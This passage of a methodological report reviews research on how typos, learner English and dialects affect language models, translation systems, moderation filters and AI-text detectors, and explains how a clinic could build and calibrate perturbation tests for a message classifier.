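| ChatGPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 65.5 | 66.7 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 60.9 | 62.7 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2 | 49.8 | 51.7 | 50.9 |
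| LLaMA-3-8B | 69.2 | 29.5 | 38.4 | 42.2 |

For LLaMA, allowing for chance explains about 9 of the 13 points. The rest may arise because the same questions are vulnerable to both kinds of error, or because Trans-EnV's vocabulary step had already made some questions unanswerable, which slips can't make any worse.

For the other three models, both predictions come within 2 points of the actual score, so only LLaMA shows a large interaction on MMLU. (The paper also gives a δ of 0.108 for ChatGPT-5.2, but the accuracies it reports imply a value of about zero.) LLaMA's result looks odd too, because slips in 10 percent of words lowered its score by 10.5 points on standard English but by only about 1 point on L2 English. The same slips lowered the other models' scores on standard English by 2 points or less. Something peculiar to LLaMA's run on standard English with slips may have produced most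 of the interaction.

On school mathematics, δ averaged almost exactly zero. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation in which GPT-4o graded the replies, the pattern reversed for the two strongest models. ChatGPT-5.2 scored 4.40 on clean text and lost 0.47 points to L2 English and 0.22 to slips at the highest rate. Averaged over all rates and first languages, its loss from the combination was 0.21 points larger than the sum of the separate losses. The combined loss was 0.15 points larger than the sum for DeepSeek, about equal to it for LLaMA, and 0.12 points smaller for Qwen. Perhaps a strong model can use good grammar to decipher typos and good spelling to decipher odd grammar, and the combination removes both aids. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the multiple-choice results for the same models show nothing similar.

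A clinic can't safely calculate the combined effect from separate tests, though for a task with fixed answers, adding the separate effects gives a decent first guess. Misspellings at a realistic rate may add only a small effect. On MMLU, misspelling 10 percent of words in the version in Spanish speakers' English lowered the four models' scores by a further 0.4 to 1.3 points.

The study also illustrates why the clinic should not add slips to its own instructions. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, so the slips in that test were in the instructions themselves. At the highest rate of slips, IFEval scores dropped by 13 to 26 points, compared with about 3 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text.

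### Brittlebench: whether errors change which model looks best

A clinic choosing between two classifiers needs to know whether the one that does better on clean text also does better on its patients' messages. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied 15 kinds of perturbation to six multiple-choice tests and ran them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, and three Llama and three Qwen3 models with downloadable weights. The perturbations included typos, split words, paraphrases, and quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt. The typo program gave each word a 50 percent chance of being altered, so this was a stress test.

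Changes to words, including typos, lowered average accuracy by 3.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.5 points for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. The other models lost between 1.6 and 4.3 points. *Brittlebench*'s headline figure, a drop of up to 12 percent, comes from surrounding the prompt with blank lines, which patients don't do. This lowered the smallest Qwen model's accuracy by up to 12.8 points.

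A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six downloadable models in 63 percent of cases. Six models form 15 pairs, and one reversed pair is enough to change the ranking, so 63 percent is not the chance that any two particular models switched order. The figure also covers every kind of perturbation.

The rank correlation better shows how much typos changed the order of the models. It is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses completely. For typos, it averaged 0.82 when the prompt contained only the question and 0.95 when it also contained worked examples. Among six models, a single swap between neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94. Typos therefore changed the order about as much as three such swaps, or roughly one pair in five, when the prompt had no worked examples, and about as much as one swap when it did. Some of these models were within a point or two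 of each other on average, so a small change could reverse them. If one classifier leads another by 10 points on clean text, typos are much less likely to change the clinic's choice.

The ranking was more stable with worked examples, but the examples didn't consistently protect models against errors. They cut the smallest Llama model's loss from word changes from 4.3 to 2.0 points, but slightly increased the loss for all three Qwen models. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason in writing before it answered reduced its drop only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

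Romanou and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from perturbations rather than from some questions being harder than others. Suppose a classifier gets one message right in all four versions and another right in two of four. The variance of its results is 0.1875, of which 0.125 comes from differences between versions of the same message, so perturbations account for two thirds. In *Brittlebench*, the share was about half for most of the downloadable models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. The share depends on which perturbations the tester includes, and it can be large even for a classifier that rarely makes mistakes. For the clinic, the flip rate and the number of missed alarms are more useful.

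Pairs of perturbations could lower scores far more than single ones. On MMLU, some pairs lowered a Qwen model's score by up to about 45 percent, and the result depended on which perturbation came first. The clinic should therefore fix the order in advance. The natural order follows how people write, with grammar and vocabulary first, then spellings and abbreviations, and typing slips last.

### What to disclose

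Consistent practice in this area is only starting to emerge, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* puts it in a request for comments on draft guidance. For a test with altered texts, a reader needs at least the following to judge or repeat the result:

- **Classifier:** its exact version, instructions, threshold and temperature, and whether it reasons before answering. Kaplan found that reasoning could almost entirely hide a change in a model's behaviour.
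- **Source messages:** where they came from, how many there are for each label, and how many the testers dropped and why.
- **Alterations:** the programs, settings and seeds, the order in which they ran, the part of the text they changed, and the evidence that people write this way. The error rate should be the one measured in the finished texts.
- **Human checks:** how many altered messages people found plausible, and how accurately they labelled them.
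- **Results:** accuracy on clean and altered messages, changes in both directions, and missed and false alarms, for each source of variation and for the combination.
- **Uncertainty:** the confidence intervals, whether the testers resampled messages or versions, the number of comparisons, and how often the classifier disagreed with itself on clean text.
- **Timing:** which of these choices the testers made before they saw the scores, and what they changed afterwards.

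It is best to publish the classifier's decision on every pair so that others can recalculate all the figures. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* does this for all 19 models. The clinic can't publish its patients' messages, but it can publish a table with one row per altered version, giving a code for the source message, the correct label, the type of alteration and the two decisions.

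## Whether artificial errors predict results on real writing

The clinic wants its test to predict how well the classifier will do on future patient messages. Finding that generated errors lower accuracy by 1.5 points is useful only if real errors would lower it by about as much. Most research on this question comes from machine translation, and the first results were discouraging.

### Systems trained on scrambled letters

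Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested three translation systems on TED talks in French, German and Czech. They took natural errors from Wikipedia's edit history for French, from learners' essays for Czech, and from both kinds of source for German. They then substituted a recorded error for every word in the clean talks that had one, which changed 40 to 51 percent of the words in the test texts.

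They also wrote four programs that made artificial errors. One swapped two neighbouring letters, one shuffled the middle letters of a word, one shuffled all its letters, and one replaced a letter with a neighbouring key. Belinkov and Bisk trained copies of one system on text with different kinds of error and tested each copy on all of them. These are some of the BLEU scores for German:

| Trained on | Clean text | Neighbouring keys | Shuffled words | Natural errors |
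|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 34.8 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 14.0 |
| Neighbouring keys | 32.9 | 33.3 | 1.2 | 13.9 |
| Shuffled words | 33.7 | 3.0 | 33.6 | 14.5 |
| Natural errors | 25.8 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 34.6 |

Training on one kind of artificial error almost removed the harm from that kind but hardly helped with natural errors. Even training on a mixture of shuffled letters and neighbouring-key typos raised the score on natural errors only to 15.6. The copy trained on words with shuffled letters learned to give letters nearly the same weight wherever they appeared in a word. This protects it against shuffling but doesn't help it recover a missing letter.

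The system trained on clean text scored higher on natural errors than on keyboard typos. But the keyboard program altered every word, while the natural errors affected only 40 percent of words, so the table doesn't show that natural errors are milder.

To see what the programs had missed, Belinkov and Bisk sorted about 40 of the German errors by hand. In 34 percent, the writer had followed the sound of the word, as in "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and in 32 percent a letter was missing. The rest included wrong verb forms, extra letters and slips between keys. With so few errors, the true share of sound-based ones could be about 20 to 50 percent. But none of the four programs could drop a letter, so they could not have produced the errors with missing letters.

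### Why a different mixture worked

Two years later, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, got the opposite result with the same three languages and the same sources of natural errors. Their program left each word of the training text unchanged with a probability of 60 percent. It deleted a letter, inserted one, replaced one at random or swapped two, each with a probability of 10 percent.

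When 39 percent of German words contained natural errors, this training raised the BLEU score from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering half of the points lost to the errors. The score rose from 11.5 to 19.4 in French and from 16.6 to 18.9 in Czech. Scores on clean text changed by less than a point.

Karpukhin and colleagues then tried each edit alone and removed each in turn from the full mixture. The table shows how this changed the German score on natural errors:

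| Edit | Used alone | Removed from the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a letter | +4.9 | −8.4 |
| Inserting a letter | +2.5 | −4.5 |
| Replacing a letter | −0.5 | −3.1 |
| Swapping two letters | +1.6 | −0.3 |

Belinkov and Bisk left out the two most useful edits, deleting and inserting letters. Unlike swapping and replacing letters, these edits change the length of a word. They also change the distances between its letters, so the system has to learn to recognise words despite such shifts.

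Karpukhin and colleagues also attribute their results to the amount of noise. Their program left most words unchanged and made new errors each time a sentence was used in training, whereas Belinkov and Bisk altered their training text once and reused it. This may have helped, but the experiments varied only the kinds of edit, so we can't tell how much.

The benefit was small at low error rates. The training added only 0.2 points when 2.4 percent of German words had natural errors, and 3.4 points when 9.7 percent did.

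It also made no clear difference on authentic posts from Reddit, where the score fell by 0.5 points for translation from English to French and rose by 0.5 in the other direction. Those posts contain fairly few misspellings and differ from standard text more in their new words, emoticons and clipped forms, such as "catho" for "catholique", which random letter edits don't imitate. Artificial errors did help in *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019), where they imitated features of social media text and training on them made a translation system more robust to naturally occurring noise.

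### Comparisons on newer models

Both of those studies put recorded errors into clean sentences. A better comparison uses texts that people wrote with errors, each paired with a correction. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) uses such pairs from MultiLexNorm, the collection of posts with standard spellings. It compares small OPUS models, each built for one language pair, with the larger systems NLLB, Tower and GPT-3.5.

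First, they added artificial errors to 10 to 100 percent of the words in clean text and measured how steeply translation quality fell. Then they had each system translate the posts in both versions and measured how much worse it did on the originals. In the English posts, 6.9 percent of the words were non-standard, and in the German ones 8.9 percent. Multiplying these shares by the harm per altered word from neighbouring-key typos gives a prediction for the posts:

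| System | English to German, predicted loss | Actual loss | German to English, predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 5.1 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| NLLB | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Tower | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Every predicted loss is within a factor of about two of the actual loss, though the comparison is rough because the two come from different texts and from related but different measures of quality. The typo results also correctly predict which systems are most and least robust. For the middle two, they show NLLB as more robust than Tower, but the results on the posts show the opposite in both directions.

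Artificial errors were a much worse guide to whether a remedy would work. Peters and Martins ran a spelling corrector on English texts before translating them into French. When at least half of the words had artificial errors, the corrector raised the OPUS model's score by more than 40 points out of 100. On Reddit posts, it lowered the scores of all four systems by more than a point. Only about 2 percent of the English words in those posts were misspelled, so the corrector had few errors to fix and many chances to change correct words. If the clinic tested a spellchecker on heavily altered messages, it could likewise overestimate the benefit, especially for drug names.

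Studies from 2025 add only limited evidence. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* used Wikipedia typos for two tasks and typos generated by a keyboard-based program for a third, so its results don't allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of error. They do show that the effect of typos depends heavily on the task. With Wikipedia typos in 14 percent of English words, the largest model's accuracy fell from 91.3 to 86.0 percent on sentence inference, but only from 99.3 to 98.7 percent on sorting requests to a voice assistant into seven types. Zhao and colleagues likewise found much larger differences between naive edits, Wikipedia errors and MulTypo in mathematics than in sentence inference.

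*Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) replaced the passages in reading tests with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history. These edits include rewording, new facts and vandalism as well as corrected spelling. Training on artificial errors made models more robust to the natural edits, sometimes more so than training on natural edits did. This contradicts Belinkov and Bisk, but the paper retrained only BERT and related models, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

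The older pattern therefore no longer holds in its strong form. Training on artificial errors can prepare a system for natural ones, and artificial tests can usually separate robust models from fragile ones. The four question-answering systems that Ravichander and colleagues tested also ranked in the same order on artificial and natural typos. It is harder to predict how much a model's performance will drop, or which of two similar models will do better. All the models in these comparisons are well behind today's best. If stronger models lose less to errors, similar models will be even harder to rank.

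There is less evidence for second-language English. Liu and colleagues generated both the learner grammar and the typos in their tests. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) started with prompts that Chinese speakers had typed to chatbots, but used a language model to translate them into English at set levels of fluency. Across 34 models, less fluent prompts got somewhat worse answers. However, the fluency ratings, which also came from a model, correlated only moderately (0.47) with the known levels of real learners. The original prompts were also in Chinese, and their writers' own English might have lowered answer quality more or less than the translations did.

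### When the amount matters and when the type does

Náplava and colleagues concluded that the amount of error matters far more than the mix of types, while *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* concluded that "error type matters". Both conclusions can be right because the studies compared different things.

Suppose each type of error does a fixed amount of harm per altered word. The total loss is then:

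loss = r × Σ sₖhₖ

Here r is the error rate, sₖ is the share of errors that are of type k, and hₖ is the harm from that type. For NLLB translating English into German, the results of Peters and Martins imply a loss of 0.26 points for each percent of words with a neighbouring-key typo, 0.22 for a dropped letter and 0.04 for a doubled letter. The table applies these figures to invented groups of writers:

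| Writers | Error rate | Wrong key | Dropped letter | Doubled letter | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Group B | 10% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Group A, twice as many errors | 20% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 4.1 |
| Doubled letters only | 10% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.4 |

Groups A and B make different errors but lose almost the same amount, while doubling the error rate doubles the loss. Náplava and colleagues made a similar comparison. Their groups of writers all made a mixture of errors, so harmful and harmless types largely averaged out.

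The last row is closer to the other study, which compared sharply different types of error separately, each at an equal distance from the original text. It put the errors in the instructions to the model rather than in the text to translate. Under those conditions, misspellings did much more damage than learners' phrasing. The experiments by Karpukhin and colleagues don't conflict with either finding, because they varied the errors in the training text and kept the test the same.

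The formula describes averages over many texts. In a single text, the position of a change can matter more than its size. Wu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the size of an edit and whether a model failed. The edit had left the sentence with the answer untouched in 71.5 percent of the questions that models still answered correctly, compared with 34.5 percent of those that at least one model now got wrong.

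Two kinds of error can also cause equal losses while affecting a model in different ways. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) reports that two perturbations can change a model's output by similar amounts while disrupting different parts of the model. A fix for one may therefore not help with the other.

The clinic should first get the error rate right and then check that no common type of error is missing. Common types are easy to leave out. The four that Marcuzzi and colleagues generate account for well under half of the corrections in learners' essays.

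### Training and testing with the same program

Developers often train a classifier on altered texts to make it more robust. Testing it with the same program that altered those texts can give a badly misleading score. In Belinkov and Bisk's German results, training on neighbouring-key typos raised the score on such typos from 6.4 to 33.3, close to the score on clean text. A tester who had only that program would have concluded that the problem was solved, but the score on natural errors fell from 14.0 to 13.9.

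This happens because a program makes errors in only a few ways, and a system can learn to undo them. For example, a classifier trained on MulTypo's output could learn to rely on the first letter of every word being right, but in patients' messages the first letter is sometimes wrong.

Recorded errors have the same weakness if the training and test texts take their misspellings from the same list. The German list covered only 1,344 words, with an average of 2.5 misspellings each. Belinkov and Bisk found that the share of test words new to the system was about the same with natural errors as with clean text. The system had therefore probably seen most of the misspellings in training, so its score of 34.6 shows that it can learn a list but doesn't show whether it can handle new misspellings.

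A smaller gap between scores on clean and altered text can also mislead, because the gap shrinks when a model gets worse on clean text. In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, training the BLOOM model on keyboard typos cut the gap for finding names in English from 6.1 to 3.4 points. Most of that reduction came from a 2.2-point drop in the score on clean text, while the score on text with typos rose by only 0.5 points.

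The clinic should make its test errors with a program that the developers didn't use and that is based on different evidence. If the clinic and the developers have to share a list of misspellings, they can divide it so that no misspelling appears in both training and test. Náplava and colleagues partly separated training from testing by estimating the error probabilities for each from different texts, but they used the same program to make both sets of errors. The clinic should also ask the vendor which programs it used in training, and count worked examples in the model's instructions as training.

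### Calibrating the generated errors on authentic messages

A small set of authentic messages can show whether the generated errors do about as much harm as real ones. The clinic can use its 200 corrected messages for this and take these steps:

1. Set aside the half of the messages that did not go into building the perturbation model. Each original and its correction form an authentic matched pair.
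2. Have nurses label the originals and the corrections, with no nurse seeing both versions of a message.
3. Run the classifier on both versions and record how far its score for the correct label falls from the correction to the original.
4. Run the perturbation model on each correction five times, at the error rate measured in the authentic messages. Record the average fall in the score.
5. For each message, subtract the authentic fall from the artificial one. Average the differences and resample patients to get an interval.

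Suppose the patients' own errors lower the score by 0.040 on average and the generated errors lower it by 0.065, a difference of 0.025. If the difference for each message has a standard deviation of 0.10 across 100 messages from different patients, the 95 percent interval for the average difference runs from about 0.005 to 0.045, so the generated errors probably lower the score more than the patients' own errors do.

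Scores work better than labels here because they show changes too small to flip a label. If only about six of the 100 decisions change, the true flip rate could be anywhere from 2 to 13 percent. A clinic whose classifier gives only labels will need several hundred more corrected messages.

Lowering the error rate until the two falls match can hide faults in the artificial errors. If a program makes too many errors but each is too mild, the two faults can cancel out. The match would hold for this classifier but could fail for the next one, much as keyboard typos gave misleading results for NLLB and Tower. The clinic should first compare the types of error in the two sets and the words they affect, correct what is wrong, and repeat the check on new messages. Running a second, unrelated classifier on the same pairs will show whether the match was luck.

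The clinic should also compare how errors are spread across the real and artificial messages. *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling* (2021) found that error rates varied widely between sentences in digitised documents, while simple error generators produced rates clustered around the average. The clinic can check for this problem in a few minutes by counting the messages in each set with no errors, one or two, and three or more.

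The corrections also need care. If an editor improves the wording as well as fixing the errors, the corrected message becomes easier to classify, and the patients' errors look more harmful than they are. *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings* (2022) acknowledges a similar problem with errors mined from existing collections of corrections, where some corrections may be better paraphrases or more fitting synonyms.

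If the two drops in accuracy still differ after these repairs, the clinic should report the result on authentic messages alongside the result on artificial ones. It can still use the generated messages to compare error rates or find weak spots, but it shouldn't present accuracy on them as a forecast of accuracy on its patients' messages.

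## What the tests show about moderation filters and other classifiers

The clinic's classifier is invented, but websites, governments and schools already use classifiers to filter comments, screen messages to chatbots and look for essays written by AI. Researchers have tested several of these classifiers on imperfect writing, and in most cases different test texts would have led to a different conclusion.

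### Perspective and the spellings people use in comments

Perspective, the toxicity classifier from Google and its sister organisation Jigsaw, gives a comment a score between 0 and 1. People sometimes respell an insult so that a filter won't recognise it. Ye, Le and Lee (2023), in *NoisyHate*, tested whether filters still catch such comments, and published the final version of the work at a conference in 2025. They built their test set in these steps:

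1. They cleaned a public collection of about 2 million comments with toxicity ratings.
2. They removed one word at a time from a comment and measured how much this changed the score from a BERT model. They then altered only the word that mattered most.
3. They replaced that word with a variant that people had written on social media, found with the same grouping by sound that CrypText uses. They favoured rare kinds of variant to make the set more diverse. This gave 2,120 sentences.
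4. Five raters compared each altered sentence with the original. Ye and colleagues dropped the sentences where raters couldn't point to the altered word, which left 1,707. The raters judged 1,339 of these to be good.

Raters discarded more than 30 percent of the abbreviations, a higher share than for most other types. Ye and colleagues suggest that missing letters make it harder to connect the variant with the original word.

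The instructions also narrowed the set by giving raters "coll" for "cool" as an example of a change that people are unlikely to write. But "coll" looks like an ordinary typing slip, since "l" is next to "o" on the keyboard. The set therefore represents deliberate respellings and provides little evidence of how a filter treats people who mistype.

At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught 81.4 percent of the original comments, the fewest of the three models tested. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, caught the most, at 91.5 percent. On the altered comments, Perspective caught the most, at 67.2 percent, followed by BERT at 55.7 percent. A website that tested only clean comments would have ranked Perspective last. But the comparison on altered comments may be a little unfair to the other two models, because a BERT model picked the words to alter.

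Every comment in the set is toxic, so these figures measure only missed cases. A filter that flagged everything would score 100 percent.

Older test sets would have given a more reassuring result. Between 2017 and 2019, several teams published machine-made edits that lowered Perspective's scores, and Ye and colleagues entered four of the published examples again in 2022:

| Original comment | Edited comment, as first published | Same edited comment in 2022 |
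|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.74 |

All four examples scored above 0.5 again, probably because Perspective's developers had trained it to handle such edits. Four examples are too few to show how often this happens. But a tester who reused them would have concluded that Perspective had become robust, when it was missing a third of the toxic comments that contained variants people had written.

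Correcting the spelling first would solve only part of the problem. Four spelling correctors restored the original word in 58 to 76 percent of cases. That range overstates their accuracy, because some variants differ from the original only in capitalization, and Ye and colleagues converted everything to lower case before comparing, so those variants matched without any correction. On abbreviations, the correctors were right in 48 to 75 percent of cases.

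Nobody will be able to repeat the Perspective tests after December 31, 2026, when the service closes. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives that date and says the company won't help users move to another tool. Many researchers have used Perspective's scores as measurements, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for their work from its closure. A clinic that rents its classifier from another company could also lose the ability to repeat its tests, which is another reason to save the classifier's decision on every test message.

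### What random edits say about Singlish

Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, mixes in Chinese, Malay and Tamil words and has its own slang and abbreviations. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that the Singapore government uses to screen text going into and out of chatbots. An OpenAI model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small classifier uses the embedding to label the text as safe or unsafe.

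To test robustness, Tan and colleagues made five copies of each text in a Singlish test set and randomly changed letters, capitals and punctuation. They report the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms:

| Filter | Original texts | With random edits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 87.1 | 85.6 | −1.5 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 64.0 | 52.2 | −11.8 |
| LionGuard 1 (the previous version) | 58.4 | 64.2 | +5.8 |

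Random typos are unlikely to have helped LionGuard 1 to understand the texts. They may have made it flag more texts of every kind, which can raise F1 in a filter that misses a lot. The formula is:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of unsafe texts flagged, FP the number of safe texts flagged and FN the number of unsafe texts missed. Suppose a test has 50 unsafe and 50 safe texts. A filter that flags 25 of the unsafe texts and 10 of the safe ones has an F1 of 50 / 85, or 58.8 percent. If typos make it flag 35 unsafe and 25 safe texts, its F1 rises to 70 / 110, or 63.6 percent, but its accuracy falls from 65 to 60 percent and it now flags half of the safe texts. Tan and colleagues give only F1 for this test, so readers can't check whether this happened.

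The random edits show that OpenAI's filter depends more on exact spelling than LionGuard 2 does. They don't show how well either filter works for people who write Singlish, because the edits would be the same for any other variety of English. The evidence about Singlish comes from the original texts, on which LionGuard 2 was 23 points ahead before any edits.

Tan and colleagues also trained the same kind of classifier separately on public English datasets, which gave an average F1 of 45.3 percent, and on comments from Singaporean forums, which gave 80.3 percent. Training on the local language therefore raised the average by 35 points, whereas random edits lowered the finished filter's score by 1.5 points.

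On a general English test set from OpenAI, the ranking was reversed, with OpenAI's filter scoring 77.1 and LionGuard 2 scoring 70.5. Adding random typos to that set still would not show how well the filters handle Singlish. A better test would start with Singaporean messages and vary them as Singaporeans do, such as by swapping in local abbreviations at the rate found in forum posts.

### Dialect prompts against typos of the same size

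Filters also check the prompts that people send to image generators. When such a filter does worse on a dialect, the cause could be the dialect itself or just that the text looks unusual. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tried to separate the two by comparing dialect prompts with prompts whose typos changed the text by about as much.

They started with 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in standard American English. GPT-5.4 rewrote each one in African American, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English. To measure how far a rewrite had moved from the original, they used embeddings from CLIP, a model that links texts and images. The similarity of two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

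cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 if the two point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. For each dialect prompt, a program then looked for a typo version that was equally far from the original:

1. It calculates the similarity between the standard prompt and the dialect prompt, say 0.85. This is the target.
2. It sets the typo rate to the middle of the possible range, which at first is 50 percent of characters, and makes that many random edits. Each edit replaces a letter, deletes one or swaps two neighbours.
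3. It calculates the similarity between the standard prompt and the typo version.
4. If the typo version is too different, the program searches the lower half of the range. If it is too similar, the program searches the upper half.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the similarity is within 0.005 of the target or it runs out of attempts, and keeps the closest version.

For example, if 50, 25 and 12.5 percent were too destructive and 6.25 percent was too mild, the program would next try about 9.4 percent. Kim and colleagues ran this search with five random seeds and averaged the results. For every dialect, the average similarities of the dialect and typo versions were within about 0.01 of each other.

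These are some of the results for three filters. The last two columns give the change in percentage points from standard English:

| Filter | Prompts flagged | Standard English | Dialect | Change with dialect | Change with typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | Harmless | 15.6% | Chicano | +28.2 | −0.1 |
| NSFW-T | Harmless | 15.6% | Jamaican | −7.5 | −0.1 |
| LatentGuard | Harmful | 37.3% | African American | +15.1 | −3.6 |
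| LatentGuard | Harmless | 3.8% | African American | +4.3 | +3.1 |
| OpenAI's filter | Harmful | 30.0% | African American | −3.1 | −1.2 |
| OpenAI's filter | Harmful | 30.0% | Jamaican | −4.6 | −2.8 |

Typos hardly changed NSFW-T's false alarms, but Chicano English nearly tripled them. A test with typos alone would have missed this increase. Whether false alarms rise or fall also depends on the filter and the dialect, so testing one dialect can't replace testing the others.

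Typos had a noticeable effect in some of the tests by Kim and colleagues, who describe it as negligible. Typos raised LatentGuard's false alarms on harmless prompts by 2.5 to 5.2 points, a larger increase than three of the five dialects caused. They also lowered OpenAI's detection rate by more than half as much as Jamaican English did. Kim and colleagues count LatentGuard's higher detection of harmful dialect prompts as over-flagging, although the filter is meant to block harmful prompts.

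### Whether equal distance means equal difficulty

Two versions of a text that are equally far from the original by CLIP's measure may not be equally hard for a filter to classify. NSFW-T is built on a different language model, and OpenAI's filter is a closed product, so CLIP's distances may not match how either filter represents the texts.

A classifier's score also depends on which words change. In one harmful prompt, a family member turns into a "grotesque, fleshy monster". The African American English version keeps those three words, while the typo version misspells two of the words that made the prompt look harmful, giving "grotgsque, flesy monster". Both versions have a CLIP similarity of 0.85 to the original, but NSFW-T's score rises from 0.77 to 0.84 for the dialect version and falls to 0.13 for the typo version.

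Equal distances also don't mean that the texts are equally hard for people. The Jamaican versions of the harmful prompts had an average similarity of 0.70. Someone from Jamaica might read them easily, but find a prompt almost illegible if it had enough random typos to reach the same score. To match difficulty, Kim and colleagues would have had to ask people to label both versions and compare how well they did on each (the human ceiling).

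The matching rules out the explanation that any text this far from the original in CLIP's space would have the same effect. Kim and colleagues also found that dialect and typos tend to move the embedding in slightly different directions, which they treat as only weak evidence.

The dialect prompts raise a bigger doubt because no native speakers wrote or checked them. Kim and colleagues had a second model translate them back into standard English, and an automatic judge found the same content in 98.5 percent of pairs. But translating back can remove exaggeration, so this check can't show whether the prompts caricature the dialect. In a harmless prompt about a boy on a skateboard, the original "dynamic jump trick" became "a sick jump trick and stuff" in the African American version, and NSFW-T's score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. The filter may have reacted to "sick" rather than to African American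 grammar.

Kim and colleagues trained a filter only on standard English, and its false-alarm rates for dialect and standard prompts differed by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When dialect prompts made up just 1 percent of the training data, the difference fell below 0.2 points. However, GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, so the filter may have learned GPT-5.4's version of each dialect rather than the way people write it.

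### AI-text detectors and non-native writers

Studies of AI-text detectors avoid this problem because they use authentic text. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61.2 percent of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with about 5 percent of the American ones. All seven detectors mislabelled the same 18 TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were mislabelled by at least one detector.

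Liang and colleagues explain this by the essays' limited vocabulary. Many detectors check how easily a language model can predict the text, since AI-generated text tends to be predictable. One measure is entropy, the average surprise per token:

H = −(1/N) Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens, and P is the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. Perplexity, the measure Liang and colleagues use, increases with entropy.

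The two groups of essays also differed in topic and in the writers' age, so Liang and colleagues tested altered versions of the essays too. When ChatGPT gave the TOEFL essays a more native-sounding vocabulary, the false alarm rate fell to 11.8 percent. When it simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the rate rose to 56.7 percent. The increase is hard to interpret because ChatGPT had rewritten part of each essay, so the detectors were not entirely wrong to flag them. The decrease doesn't have this problem, since ChatGPT's involvement should have made the detectors more likely to flag the TOEFL essays.

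*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) repeated the comparison in Czech, using 450 essays by non-native speakers and 450 by native-speaking schoolchildren. The non-native essays had higher average entropy, 3.48 against 3.19, whereas the same method gave 2.5 for non-native writers and 2.99 for native ones on the English essays from the earlier study. The paper also tested three kinds of detector and found no systematic bias against non-native writers. The simplest detector, which counts words, wrongly flagged 8.7 percent of the non-native essays and 6.2 percent of the native ones, a difference that could be chance. It also flagged 80 percent of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT existed.

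Al Ali and colleagues attribute the contrast to a limited vocabulary making a text more predictable while errors make it less so. Suppose a correctly spelled word has a probability of 0.1, which adds 2.3 to the sum, and a misspelling has a probability of 0.001, which adds 6.9. If each word is one token, misspelling one word in 20 raises the average by 0.23, almost as much as the difference between the two Czech groups. Czech has many word endings to get wrong, which may be why errors have the stronger effect there.

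A tester who built a perturbation set for these detectors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about English learners, depending on which changes the set included. Adding misspellings to native speakers' essays would probably make the detectors less likely to flag them, which would suggest that learners' essays are also less likely to be flagged. Simplifying the vocabulary would suggest the opposite. To predict how often the detectors flag learners' essays, the set would need both changes, in the proportions found in learners' actual writing.

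The largest test uses authentic matched pairs. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, took 135,389 documents by non-native writers from an editing company, each with the version that a native-speaking editor had corrected. They ran 13 detectors on both. These are false alarms for some of the detectors on documents from 2018 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT:

| Detector | Original | Edited |
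|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

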